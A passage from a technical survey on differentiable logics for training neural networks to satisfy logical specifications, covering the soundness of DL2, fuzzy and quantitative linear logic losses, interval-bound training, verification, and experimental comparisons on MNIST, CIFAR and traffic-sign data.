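| Distance from the data point | Shift in output | Specification | Loss as printed | Loss with only the sign corrected | Loss with both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | holds | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.24 | fails | 0 | 0 | 0.00014 |

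As printed, the formula penalises the data point itself but not the violation. These look like transcription errors, but a programmer who copied the formula would train against the wrong target.

Ślusarz and colleagues implemented their language in Vehicle, a tool for specifying and checking neural networks. In the extended paper, they report results from random sampling and leave the search for minima and maxima to future work. Vehicle's *Quantifiers* page lists training as "fully supported" for specifications over infinite sets. Vehicle can therefore produce a loss for such a specification, but zero loss at the sampled inputs doesn't prove that the specification holds for the whole set.

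### What independent tests can establish

Random samples can support a statistical claim if the developer stops training before drawing them. Suppose the fixed network violates the specification on a fraction r of inputs. The probability that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r were 1 per cent or more, the probability of 300 passes in a row would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So 300 passes in a row give 95 per cent confidence that r is below 1 per cent.

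The number of passes needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million passes, and no number of passes can show that the rate is exactly zero.

The bound fails if the network depends on the test inputs. The function built from distances above passes at every sample that defined it but violates the specification on 98 per cent of the interval. The problem is milder when a developer tests 20 networks and keeps one that passes. Each network then has to pass about 600 tests, instead of 300, to retain 95 per cent confidence in whichever one is kept.

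The violation rate also applies only to the sampled distribution, and a deliberate search may easily find a violation that is rare under it. Suppose a function adds up the changes to 784 pixels, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and the specification requires the total to be at most 10. The total reaches 78.4 when every change is 0.1. If the changes are independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel out, and the total exceeds 10 with a probability below one in a hundred million, so three million random tests would almost certainly pass. A gradient search finds a violation almost immediately because it raises every pixel at once. Random testing is suitable for inputs that occur by chance, but protecting against an adversary requires a worst-case guarantee.

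### A grid with a margin

Samples can prove a claim about every input if something limits how fast the function changes between samples. A function has *Lipschitz constant* K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d.

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant K = 5 on the interval from 0 to 1, and the specification is f(x) ≤ 1. Suppose also that we divide the interval into 25 cells of width 0.04 and evaluate f at the midpoint of each. Every input lies within 0.02 of a midpoint, so f can exceed its value there by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If f is at most 0.9 at all 25 midpoints, it is therefore at most 1 everywhere. This means that zero loss at every midpoint guarantees the specification if the loss is the tightened hinge max(f(x) − 0.9, 0). Zero loss under the original hinge max(f(x) − 1, 0) would not be enough, since f could be 1 at a midpoint and 1.1 at the edge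 of the cell.

The function built from distances fails this test. Its Lipschitz constant is 1000, so a margin of 0.1 requires 5,000 cells, and checking their midpoints reveals the violations.

The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If distance is the largest change to any one input, the same resolution takes 25² = 625 points for two inputs, about 95 trillion for ten, and about 10¹⁰⁹⁶ for a 784-pixel image. Even dividing each pixel's range into only two cells would require about 10²³⁶ points.

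The constant K also has to be a proven upper bound, because the steepest slope found in a sample may not be the steepest overall. Multiplying the bounds for the individual layers of a network gives a valid K, but often one that is larger than necessary, and a larger K requires a wider margin or a finer grid.

### Upper bounds on the worst-case loss

A search such as PGD returns the loss at a particular input, so its result can never exceed the worst-case loss over the region. If the search returns zero, the worst-case loss may still be positive. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If that bound is zero, the worst-case loss is also zero, and the specification holds throughout the region.

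In *ART*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) train directly on an upper bound of the loss. They compute it by *abstract interpretation*, which passes a set of inputs through the network and returns a set that contains every possible output. In the simplest version, the sets are intervals.

Their example is a driving monitor that receives an object's speed v, between 0 and 5, and its angle θ, between 0.5 and 2.5. The score y₁ for "report" must exceed the score y₂ for "ignore". The network computes

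p₁ = v + 0.5θ and p₂ = v − θ,
q₁ = ReLU(p₁) and q₂ = ReLU(p₂),
y₁ = q₁ − q₂ and y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂.

The smallest possible p₂ is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 and the largest is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so q₂ lies between 0 and 4.5. Likewise, q₁ lies between 0.25 and 6.25. So y₁ is at least 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25, and y₂ is at most 3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625. The loss is the distance from the outputs to the line y₁ = y₂, which is (y₂ − y₁)/√2 when y₂ is larger. The loss is therefore at most 11.875/√2, or about 8.4.

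The true worst case, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, is 6.375/√2, or about 4.5. The bound is higher because the intervals don't capture how the quantities depend on each other. The value −4.25 for y₁ combines the smallest q₁, which requires v = 0, with the largest q₂, which requires v = 5.

Smaller regions reduce this error. When Lin and colleagues halve the ranges of v and θ, the bounds for the four resulting regions lie between about 2.2 and 6.5. Their training method alternates between changing the weights to lower the bounds and splitting the regions further. In the example, the largest bound reaches zero after 11 iterations, with 76 regions. The regions cover all permitted inputs, so the result holds for every one.

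The loss is also zero when y₁ = y₂, although the specification requires y₁ > y₂. Zero loss therefore proves only that y₁ ≥ y₂. Training for y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.01, or with any other positive margin, would make zero loss prove the strict inequality.

An upper bound on the loss gives a sound but incomplete test. A positive bound may come from a real violation or from imprecision. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic only shows that the output lies between −1 and 1. For the specification y ≤ 0.5, the bound on the loss is therefore 0.5, even though the network is correct. Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately lowers the bound to zero.

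Goyal and colleagues use interval bounds without a logical loss. Gradient descent trains all the layers except the last, and a constraint solver looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the specification for every value within the bounds on that layer's inputs. A gradient step on the earlier layers then shifts those bounds and can undo the guarantee, so the method evaluates and saves the network before that step. The guarantee covers only inputs inside a box, which by default extends from the smallest to the largest value of each feature in the training data.

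*Trainify* includes verification in the reinforcement learning training loop. It trains on a finite set of coarse abstract states and refines them using counterexamples.

### Verification after training

A developer can also train with any loss and then use a verifier for the proof. The verifier checks the specification directly, so the result does not depend on whether the loss was sound. A network trained with Łukasiewicz's logic can pass, even though zero loss in that logic does not guarantee that a formula with "or" is satisfied. A network can also fail despite having zero DL2 loss at every sampled input.

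Verification involves the same trade-off between precision and computation as abstract training. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020) replaces a large network with a smaller one that over-approximates it, so that a property proved for the small network also holds for the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample in the small network, the original may still satisfy the property, so the method refines the small network and tries again.

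A developer can combine verification with the statistical test by drawing 300 new data points after training and running the verifier on the region around each. If the verifier proves the specification throughout all 300 regions, then, with 95 per cent confidence, the specification holds throughout the region around at least 99 per cent of data points from the same distribution. This bounds the probability that Fischer and colleagues set out to maximise. A point on which the verifier runs out of time must count as a failure. If the developer uses PGD instead of the verifier, 300 passes bound only how often PGD would find a violation.

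## What does a small but non-zero loss tell us?

Capucci and colleagues see little use in DL2's equivalence between zero loss and satisfying the specification, because training usually stops at a small positive loss. They also argue that the equivalence does not explain why lowering the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying its specification.

The loss can reach zero at a single input, but its average over thousands of inputs rarely does, so a developer needs to know how to interpret an average of, say, 10⁻⁶.

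### A bound for DL2

Fischer and colleagues don't state a result about small positive losses, but their rules imply a bound. Suppose a formula has a DL2 loss of at most ε, where ε is at most 1.

- "And" adds losses that are never negative, so each part has a loss of at most ε. In a conjunction of comparisons, every output therefore misses its limit by at most ε.
- "Or" multiplies losses. If all k disjuncts had losses above the k-th root of ε, the product would exceed ε. At least one disjunct therefore has a loss of at most ε^(1/k).

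The root makes a large difference. The table shows how far the best disjunct can be from true when the loss of the "or" is 10⁻⁶.

| Number of disjuncts | DL2's product | Minimum of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10⁻⁶ |

Long disjunctions occur in practice. In one experiment, Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps each node of a graph is from a source node. The specification includes an "or" over pairs of neighbouring nodes, which requires that in at least one pair, one node's distance is exactly one more than the other's. With ten such pairs, the "or" can have a loss of 10⁻⁶ even if every pair is off by a quarter of a step.

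The bound cannot be improved in general, because the outputs u = v = 0.001 give a loss of exactly 10⁻⁶ for "u ≤ 0 or v ≤ 0". But it can be loose for a particular formula. In the running example, (y ≤ 1) ∧ (z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5), the two factors z − 2 and 5 − z add up to 3, so when z is between 2 and 5, one of them is at least 1.5. So if the loss is 10⁻⁶, z is within 7 × 10⁻⁷ of a permitted value, much closer than the 10⁻³ in the table.

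For formulas that mix "and" and "or", we can define a *width*. An atom has width 1, an "and" has the larger of its two parts' widths, and an "or" has their sum. The running example has width 2. If a formula of width w has a loss of at most ε, it becomes true once we relax every comparison by τ = ε^(1/w), so that y ≤ 1 becomes y ≤ 1 + τ.

The proof, another induction, shows that if the relaxed formula is false, the original formula's loss exceeds τʷ. A false relaxed atom has a loss above τ. For "and", one relaxed part is false, and its loss alone exceeds τʷ because τ is at most 1. For "or", both relaxed parts are false, and multiplying their losses adds the exponents. Since τʷ = ε, a loss of at most ε means the relaxed formula is true.

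This partly answers the second complaint of Capucci and colleagues, because lowering the loss also lowers the largest possible violation. But a tiny violation can still produce a large loss. If the specification is z ≤ 2 or z ≥ 1002, then z = 2.001 exceeds the first limit by only 0.001, yet the loss is about 1.

Averaging weakens the bound further. If 60,000 data points have an average loss of 10⁻⁶, a single point can have a loss of 0.06 when all the others have none. With two disjuncts, that point could miss both by 0.24. The average does ensure that at most one point in a thousand has a loss of 10⁻³ or more, and at the remaining points the better of two disjuncts is off by less than 0.032. Recording the largest loss along with the average gives a more useful bound and takes almost no extra computation.

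### Formulas with a tolerance

The third column of the table uses the minimum for "or". If we also use the maximum for "and", then a loss is at most τ exactly when the formula is true with every comparison relaxed by τ. The earlier induction proves this with the interval from 0 to τ as the truth set, because the maximum of several losses is at most τ exactly when all of them are, and the minimum is at most τ exactly when at least one of them is. Any threshold worked in Gödel's logic for the same reason.

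Relaxed formulas of this kind have an established theory. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, write every atom as t ≥ 0 or t > 0. The *δ-weakening* of a formula replaces each 0 with −δ, and the *δ-strengthening* replaces it with δ. With δ = 0.01, the running example has these two variants:

- weakened: (y ≤ 1.01) ∧ (z ≤ 2.01 ∨ z ≥ 4.99)
- strengthened: (y ≤ 0.99) ∧ (z ≤ 1.99 ∨ z ≥ 5.01)

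The strengthened formula implies the original, which implies the weakened one. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) points out that an equality t = 0 weakens to |t| ≤ δ, and that the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities stops mattering once formulas are weakened. DL2 uses the constant ξ only to mark that difference, so a developer who accepts a tolerance can omit ξ.

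Gao and colleagues introduced the tolerance because no algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the sine function. They prove that an algorithm can always correctly report either that the formula is true or that its δ-strengthening is false. The algorithm converts the formula into a single number, using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", as in STL. Quantifiers over bounded intervals also become minima and maxima. It then computes this number to within about δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, the exact number is positive and the formula is true. Otherwise the exact number is below δ, so the strengthened formula is false.

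A statement can be true even when its strengthened version is false. One example in the paper states that for every x₁ from 0 to 1 there is an x₂ from 0 to x₁ such that e^x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. This is true, but at x₁ = 0 the only choice is x₂ = 0, so the statement's number is 0. The algorithm correctly reports that the strengthened version is false.

A formula is *δ-robust* if it is true, or if it remains false when weakened by δ. For such a formula, a loss below δ under the minimum and maximum proves that the original is true. However, Gao and colleagues show that if truth is undecidable for a class of statements, δ-robustness is undecidable for that class too, so a developer cannot count on being able to check it.

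Training on a δ-strengthened formula avoids the problem. Weakening that formula by δ gives back the original, so the loss only has to be small, not zero. In the running example with δ = 0.01, a DL2 loss below 0.01² = 10⁻⁴ on the strengthened formula proves that the original formula holds at that input.

With ten disjuncts, the DL2 loss would have to be below 10⁻²⁰ to guarantee that at least one disjunct's loss is below 0.01, whereas the minimum would only have to be below 0.01. A practical compromise is to train with the product, which usually gives every disjunct a gradient, and evaluate the result with the minimum and maximum. Equalities need an explicit tolerance first, as with a robustness margin.

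### Proofs that have degrees

The bound turns each small loss into a yes-or-no statement about a slightly easier formula. Capucci and colleagues instead propose giving up the yes-or-no verdict. Their *quantitative linear logic* (QLL) assigns numbers to proofs as well as formulas. It builds on linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption.

In ordinary logic, a statement either has a proof or does not, but in QLL every proof also has a *validity*, a number from 0 to infinity. The axiom "A follows from A" has validity 1. Another axiom lets any statement follow from any other, but with validity 0. Each further rule combines the validities of the proofs it builds on by a fixed operation. The *provability* of a statement is the highest validity among all its proofs, and Capucci and colleagues show that finding it requires checking only finitely many proofs.

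The operations for "and" and "or" depend on a positive number p, called the *hardness*. For two degrees a and b,

- a "or" b = (aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p)
- a "and" b = (a⁻ᵖ + b⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p).

As p grows, these approach the maximum and the minimum. For finite p they are smooth, and each increases whenever one of its positive, finite parts increases.

A loss is minus the natural logarithm of a degree, so degree 1 corresponds to loss 0 and smaller degrees to larger losses. For two losses a and b, the connectives become

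- a "and" b = (1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), a smooth maximum
- a "or" b = −(1/p) × ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)), a smooth minimum.

These are the log-sum-exp functions from the discussion of smoothing, with p in place of k. QLL has a second "and" that adds losses, as DL2 does, but specifications normally use the smooth one.

Anyone implementing the logic should check the printed formulas. The summary table in the paper by Capucci and colleagues gives the connectives as above, but a displayed equation next to it appears to swap them. The paper's code listing for Vehicle has the right "and", but its "or" appears to be missing a minus sign. Without that sign, a larger violation would lower the loss. Flinkow and colleagues print both connectives correctly.

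The atoms have no hinge, so the loss of y ≤ 1 is y − 1, which is negative when y is below 1. The next table evaluates the running example at y = 1 and z = 3 with p = 1.

| Formula | Loss | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z ≤ 2 | 1 | 0.368 |
| z ≥ 5 | 2 | 0.135 |
| z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5 | 0.687 | 0.503 |
| the whole formula | 1.094 | 0.335 |

With p = 1, "or" adds the degrees, which gives 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503. "And" takes the reciprocal of the sum of the reciprocals, which gives 1/(1/1 + 1/0.503) = 0.335. With the exact maximum and minimum, the loss would be 1.

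The atom y ≤ 1 is already true here, but the slope of the whole loss with respect to y is still about 0.33, whereas a DL2 loss is flat wherever the formula holds. Flinkow and colleagues consider the remaining slope an advantage, because the inner search can use it to find nearby inputs that violate the specification. However, negative losses can cancel violations in an average, as with STL robustness without a hinge.

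### The price of repeating a formula

In Boolean logic, "A and A" means the same as A. In QLL, if A has loss a, then "A and A" has loss a + ln(2)/p and "A or A" has loss a − ln(2)/p. Each loss differs from a by 0.693 at p = 1 and by 0.139 at p = 5, the hardness Flinkow and colleagues used in their experiments.

Capucci and colleagues derive the same value from a proof. To show that A follows from "A or A", the proof has to cover both disjuncts, each with validity 1. The rule combines these validities with the operation for "and", which gives 2^(−1/p), or one half at p = 1. The negative logarithm of this result is ln(2)/p.

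They regard this drawback as relevant only to proof theory, but it also shifts the point where the loss changes sign. This smoothing error can make a false "or" pass and a true "and" fail.

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no bound relating the loss value to the truth of the specification. At a single input, the error bound for log-sum-exp gives one. If an "or" of k comparisons has loss L, then at least one comparison misses its limit by no more than L + ln(k)/p. With two comparisons and p = 5, the bound is 0.139 even when L is 0, whereas DL2's bound shrinks to zero as the loss does. A larger p tightens the bound but concentrates the gradient on fewer comparisons.

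### What the adequacy theorem adds

Capucci and colleagues connect proofs with a network by fixing an input and turning the network's outputs and the labels into axioms. Each atom is provable with a validity equal to its degree. Applying the same construction to the three comparisons in the running example gives axioms with validities 1, 0.368 and 0.135. The rule for "or" combines the last two into 0.503, and the rule for "and" combines this with 1 to give 0.335. The proof repeats the calculation in the table.

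For every formula, e^(−loss) equals the formula's provability from the network's axioms (Theorem 6.4). A proof that follows the structure of the formula, as in the example, has this score. No other proof can score higher, because no rule gives its conclusion a higher validity than the loss allows.

Capucci and colleagues call the result quantitative adequacy, meaning that every value of the loss has a logical interpretation. Part of this is true by definition, because they define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula as e^(−loss). Anyone could define the same quantity for DL2 or any other loss, and lowering the loss would then always increase "satisfaction" in this sense.

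The link to provability is a real addition, because it allows inferences from one loss to another. If ψ follows from φ with provability c, then combining the two proofs multiplies their validities, so

loss of ψ ≤ loss of φ − ln(c).

Buffelli and Tsamoura's formulas (X₁ ∧ X₂) ∨ X₁ and X₁ are equivalent. In QLL, X₁ follows from the longer formula with a validity of 2^(−1/p), and the longer formula follows from X₁ with a validity of at least 1. For every network and input, the loss of the longer formula is therefore never above that of X₁ and never more than ln(2)/p below it. DL2 has no such limit. If X₁ has a DL2 loss of 1 and X₂ has a loss of 9, the longer formula has a loss of (1 + 9) × 1 = 10.

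For some specifications, the degree also has a familiar meaning. In the Vehicle listing, a network assigns label i to an image if the score of i is at least the score of every label, including i itself. If sⱼ is the score of label j, the QLL loss is

(1/p) × ln(sum over all j of e^(p(sⱼ − sᵢ))).

When p = 1, the loss is the cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers, and e^(−loss) is the probability that the network assigns to label i. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first label has a loss of 0.408 and a provability of 0.665.

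This loss is never exactly zero, because label i always contributes 1 to the sum and the other labels contribute something positive, so a theorem about zero loss would be useless here. A small enough loss still proves that the specification holds. If another label scored at least as high as i, the sum would be at least 2, so a loss below ln(2)/p proves that i has the highest score. At p = 1, this is the familiar fact that a label with a probability above one half must be the most likely one. With ten labels, a loss above ln(10)/p proves that i does not have the highest score, and a loss between the two thresholds doesn't determine whether it does.

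For comparisons of physical quantities, the degree is harder to interpret. It is not a probability, since it can exceed 1 (a loss of −2 gives a degree of 7.4). It also depends on the units. If an output exceeds its limit by one metre, the degree is 0.37 when the output is measured in metres and e^(−1000) when it is measured in millimetres. Capucci and colleagues suggest reading provability as a rate of exchange between resources, but this does not help an engineer decide whether a degree of 0.37 is acceptable. The weakened formula does help, because its tolerance is in the same units as the limit.

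Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version of the theorem, in which a network satisfies a formula if and only if the formula's provability is above 0. This threshold is too low for a network, because provability is e^(−loss), which is positive for every finite loss. The running example at z = 3 would count as satisfied, although its provability is only 0.335. The threshold makes sense in pure logic, where an unprovable formula has provability 0.

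A better threshold is provability 1, which corresponds to loss 0. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is true exactly when its loss is at most 0, provided the loss uses the exact maximum and minimum. However, they define ¬φ as true whenever the loss of φ is at least 0, so at y = 1 both y ≤ 1 and its negation count as true. The theorem agrees with ordinary Boolean truth for formulas built from ≤, "and" and "or".

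Theorem 6.4 covers one input at a time, and the logic has no "for all" over a continuous region. Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers, written as integrals, each with its own hardness. The largest loss over a region would then be a "for all" of infinite hardness, and the average loss over the training data a "for all" of hardness 1.

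## Do networks trained with sound losses satisfy their specifications?

Networks trained with a logical loss usually satisfy their specification more often than networks trained on data alone, but much less often than tests on attacked inputs suggest. A proof of soundness establishes what zero loss would mean, but it does not ensure that training reaches zero. A network can also reach zero loss in a way that defeats the purpose of the specification.

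### When the data pull the other way

Suppose the prediction loss is (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and the specification is x ≤ 0. The hinge max(x, 0) and its square are both sound and complete losses for this atom. The table shows where the total loss is lowest when either one is added to the prediction loss with weight λ.

| Weight λ | Minimum with the hinge | Minimum with the squared hinge |
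|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.5 |
| 2 | x = 0 | x = 0.333 |
| 9 | x = 0 | x = 0.1 |
| 99 | x = 0 | x = 0.01 |

At x = 0 the prediction loss has slope −2, so minimising it increases x. The weighted hinge has slope λ at every positive x, so any weight λ of at least 2 keeps x at 0. The squared hinge has slope 2λx, which approaches 0 as x approaches the limit. It cancels the slope of the prediction loss at x = 1/(1 + λ), which is above the limit for every finite weight.

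DL2 uses the hinge, but it multiplies the losses of formulas joined by "or", which can produce a squared hinge. The formula "x ≤ 0 or x ≤ 0" has the DL2 loss max(x, 0)². No weight brings this loss to zero in this example, although a weight of 2 is enough for the equivalent formula x ≤ 0.

The weight λ that the logical term needs depends on the slope of the prediction loss, which changes throughout training. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues therefore reset λ as training proceeds, so that the gradient of the logical term is half as long as that of the prediction term. This rule would fail in the example above, because the two gradients point in opposite directions and the prediction gradient is always twice as long, so x moves to 1. In a network with thousands of parameters, the gradients seldom oppose each other exactly, so the logical term still has an effect.

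### Losses that give no direction

Training can also stall without any conflict. When two numbers between 0 and 1 must both equal 1, the Łukasiewicz-style loss that Fischer and colleagues criticised is flat wherever the numbers add up to less than 1, such as at (0.2, 0.2). This region contains half of all possible starting points. For n numbers, only 1/n! of starting points have a nonzero slope, which is about one in 3.6 million for ten numbers.

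Training with an exact loss can stall too. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider the formula "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2". The first part can never be true, and the second is true from v = 2/3 upwards. At v = 0, the losses of the two parts are 1 and 2. Taking the minimum for "or" selects the loss of the impossible part, whose slope there is zero, so gradient descent stays at v = 0. DL2 multiplies the two losses instead. The product is zero at exactly the same values of v as the minimum, but it has slope −3 at v = 0 and falls all the way to v = 2/3, so descent from v = 0 can reach a solution.

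### Making the premise false

DL2 treats "P implies Q" as "not P or Q" and multiplies the losses of the two parts, so making P false is enough to bring the loss to zero. Let a be the amount by which the network's output must change to make P false, and b the amount needed to make Q true. The loss is ab, so gradient descent reduces each quantity at a rate proportional to the other. If descent can adjust both directly and takes small steps, a² − b² stays constant and the smaller quantity reaches zero first. Starting from a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, descent makes P false while b is still 0.3.

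Li and colleagues show the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the labels of all sixes from the training data and instead supplied the rule that if the network classifies an image as a nine after a half-turn, it should classify the original as a six. A network trained without the label "six" gives it almost no probability, so the rule's conclusion, Q, is far from true. The network can satisfy the rule more easily by no longer classifying upside-down sixes as nines. The last three columns of the table cover only images of sixes.

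| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Rule holds (%) | Premise false (%) | Conclusion true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

With DL2, the rule held for 91.3 per cent of sixes, but the network labelled none of the sixes correctly. This does not contradict soundness, because the formula is true in those cases, but it is weaker than its author intended.

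The remedy gives each part of a connective an adjustable weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the loss of a compound formula is the weighted sum of the losses of its parts. For "or", training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so they shift towards the part that is easier to satisfy for that input. For "and", training adjusts them to raise the loss, so they shift towards the worst violation. The weights start out equal, so every part gets some gradient at first. Once they have converged, the loss is the exact minimum of the hinges for "or" and the exact maximum for "and", and Li and colleagues prove that it is then zero if and only if the formula is true. They also replace the fixed λ with a scale that training estimates from the average logical loss, so that the logical term counts for more as violations shrink.

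This changes how training proceeds, but a false premise still gives zero loss. On the digits, the method made the conclusion true for nearly all sixes, but no theorem guarantees that it avoids the shortcut for other rules.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on three other tasks:

- reading handwritten arithmetic formulas, where two operators may not stand next to each other (with labels for 2 per cent of the data)
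- predicting shortest distances in a graph, which must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality
- classifying CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, where each group of related labels must have a total probability of 0 or 1.

Each cell of the next table shows prediction quality, then the percentage of cases in which the specification held. Prediction quality is accuracy in per cent, except for the distances, where it is mean squared error (lower is better).

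| Task | Labels only | DL2 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic formulas | 57.4 / 64.0 | 62.9 / 57.5 | 65.1 / 82.4 |
| Shortest distances | 8.90 / 43.9 | 14.21 / 65.3 | 7.09 / 69.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 network | 51.0 / 63.0 | 32.6 / 31.2 | 53.4 / 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 network | 46.6 / 48.5 | 45.3 / 78.4 | 56.0 / 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet100 network | 36.2 / 39.7 | 40.8 / 62.2 | 51.4 / 88.2 |

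In two cases, training with DL2 made the specification hold less often than training without any logic. The VGG16 result is the opposite of what Fischer and colleagues found in 2019 with almost the same rule, dataset and architecture. In their experiment, DL2 raised prediction accuracy from 45.2 to 47.4 per cent and satisfaction of the rule from 74.8 to 90.9 per cent. Both teams used 10,000 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled images, but their training schedules differed, and Li and colleagues' results for DL2 on VGG16 varied widely between runs. Such details evidently determine whether training with the same sound loss makes the specification hold more or less often.

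Li and colleagues counted an atom as true if it missed its limit by at most 0.01, or by at most 1 for the distances. They measured satisfaction on test data and did not run a verifier.

### The first DL2 results

Fischer and colleagues compared DL2 only with ordinary training. The table gives some of their results for specifications that cover a neighbourhood of each image. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, each with one of ten labels.

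| Specification | Data | Prediction accuracy, ordinary → DL2 (%) | Specification holds, ordinary → DL2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true label keeps a high probability | CIFAR-10 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0 → 99.95 |
| Cars score higher as trucks than as dogs, and similar rules | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 |
| The outputs change slowly with the input | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0 → 98.64 |
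| Outputs between two images interpolate theirs | MNIST | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 |

The interpolation rule had both the weakest result and the smallest weight (λ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for the other three rules). Its low figure may be due to the small weight as much as to the difficulty of the rule.

DL2 did well when there were no labels to conflict with it. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict distances in a graph using only the logical properties of distance. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances.

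The 99.95 per cent in the first row is hard to explain. The appendix sets the threshold for the true label's log-probability at 0.52, but a log-probability cannot be above zero, so the intended threshold is presumably a probability of 0.52. In that case, a network that meets the specification around an image must also label the image itself correctly, since no other label can have a higher probability. The specification could then hold for at most the 92.18 per cent of test images that the network labels correctly. Either the search missed violations at the images themselves, or the 99.95 per cent figure measures something else, such as the network's raw scores or its behaviour on other images. A verifier would have settled this, but Fischer and colleagues did not use one.

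### DL2 against the fuzzy logics

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, tried to compare the logics fairly. In a preliminary study in 2023 they had chosen the loss weights by grid search, which tries a fixed set of values, and they concluded that poor weights had kept the logics from performing at their best. For the 2024 paper they used GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that both losses fall at similar rates. They also searched for violations near each image with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step sizes.

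The first specification requires that the output probabilities shift by at most 0.1 when each pixel changes by up to ε. It contains no connectives, so experiments with it compare only the rules for atoms. The fuzzy rule divides the violation by |x| + |y|, which avoids the errors that previously published rules produce for negative numbers.

| Data | Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Holds under attack (%) |
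|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | ordinary | 99.17 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 92.97 | 80.82 |
| | fuzzy | 91.02 | 93.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | ordinary | 89.79 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 79.22 | 58.14 |
| | fuzzy | 75.23 | 86.89 |

The fuzzy rule gave higher satisfaction but lower accuracy, which may be partly because its loss is steeper. Just above the limit of 0.1, the fuzzy loss rises five times as fast as the DL2 loss, so it has a stronger effect on training at the same λ. GradNorm should compensate for some of this, but a full comparison would vary the weight and plot accuracy against satisfaction for each logic.

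For the connectives, they used photographs of German traffic signs. The signs fall into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and each group's total probability must be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Like the running example, this specification has a forbidden gap, so an unsound "or" matters.

| Training | Sound "or"? | Prediction accuracy (%) | Holds under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
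| Ordinary | – | 98.66 | 63.61 |
| DL2 | yes | 98.27 | 88.61 |
| Gödel | yes | 98.32 | 93.58 |
| Product | yes | 98.27 | 92.77 |
| Łukasiewicz | no | 98.05 | 94.21 |
| Yager | no | 98.23 | 93.08 |

The Łukasiewicz loss did best, although it is zero in part of the gap. With the fuzzy comparison rule, the degrees of the two atoms add up to at least 1 for every total above about 0.90, so the loss is zero between 0.90 and 0.98, where the specification is false. This fault probably had little visible effect on the results because the prediction loss already pushes the correct group's probability towards 1. The differences among the fuzzy logics are also small, and it appears that each logic was tested with an attack based on its own loss.

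False premises were again a problem in two specifications with implications. On MNIST, the rule was roughly that if the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the true label must together be at least three times as probable as the odd digits. The rule also required the same with even and odd exchanged. Under attack, it held for 72.39 per cent of images with DL2 and for over 99.5 per cent with Łukasiewicz logic, Yager logic and two versions of product logic. With those four fuzzy logics, the networks produced the same pattern for every image, with one premise always true and the other always false.

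Prediction accuracy stayed near 91 per cent because a network can follow this pattern and still rank the correct digit first. For a picture of a seven, a network could give a probability of 0.25 to seven and 0.15 to each of the five even digits. The even total is then 0.75, exactly three times the odd total. The premise about odd digits is false, and seven is still the most likely label.

The rules for CIFAR-10 had the form "if cat has a probability of at least 0.1, then dog is at least as likely as frog". With Łukasiewicz's logic, they held for 97.07 per cent of attacked images, but prediction accuracy fell from 62.83 to 18.66 per cent because the networks had learned the shortcut of making the premises false by giving correct labels low probabilities. With DL2, the rules held for only 61.69 per cent of attacked images, but accuracy rose to 65.54 per cent, so a ranking by satisfaction alone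 would have put Łukasiewicz's logic first despite its much lower accuracy.

### What a verifier found

Flinkow and colleagues then ran Marabou, a verifier that can prove or disprove such specifications for small networks, on 500 MNIST test images. The specification required the true label's raw score to stay at or above 3 when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. They limited Marabou to 30 seconds per image.

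| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Holds under attack (%) | Proved | Disproved | Timed out |
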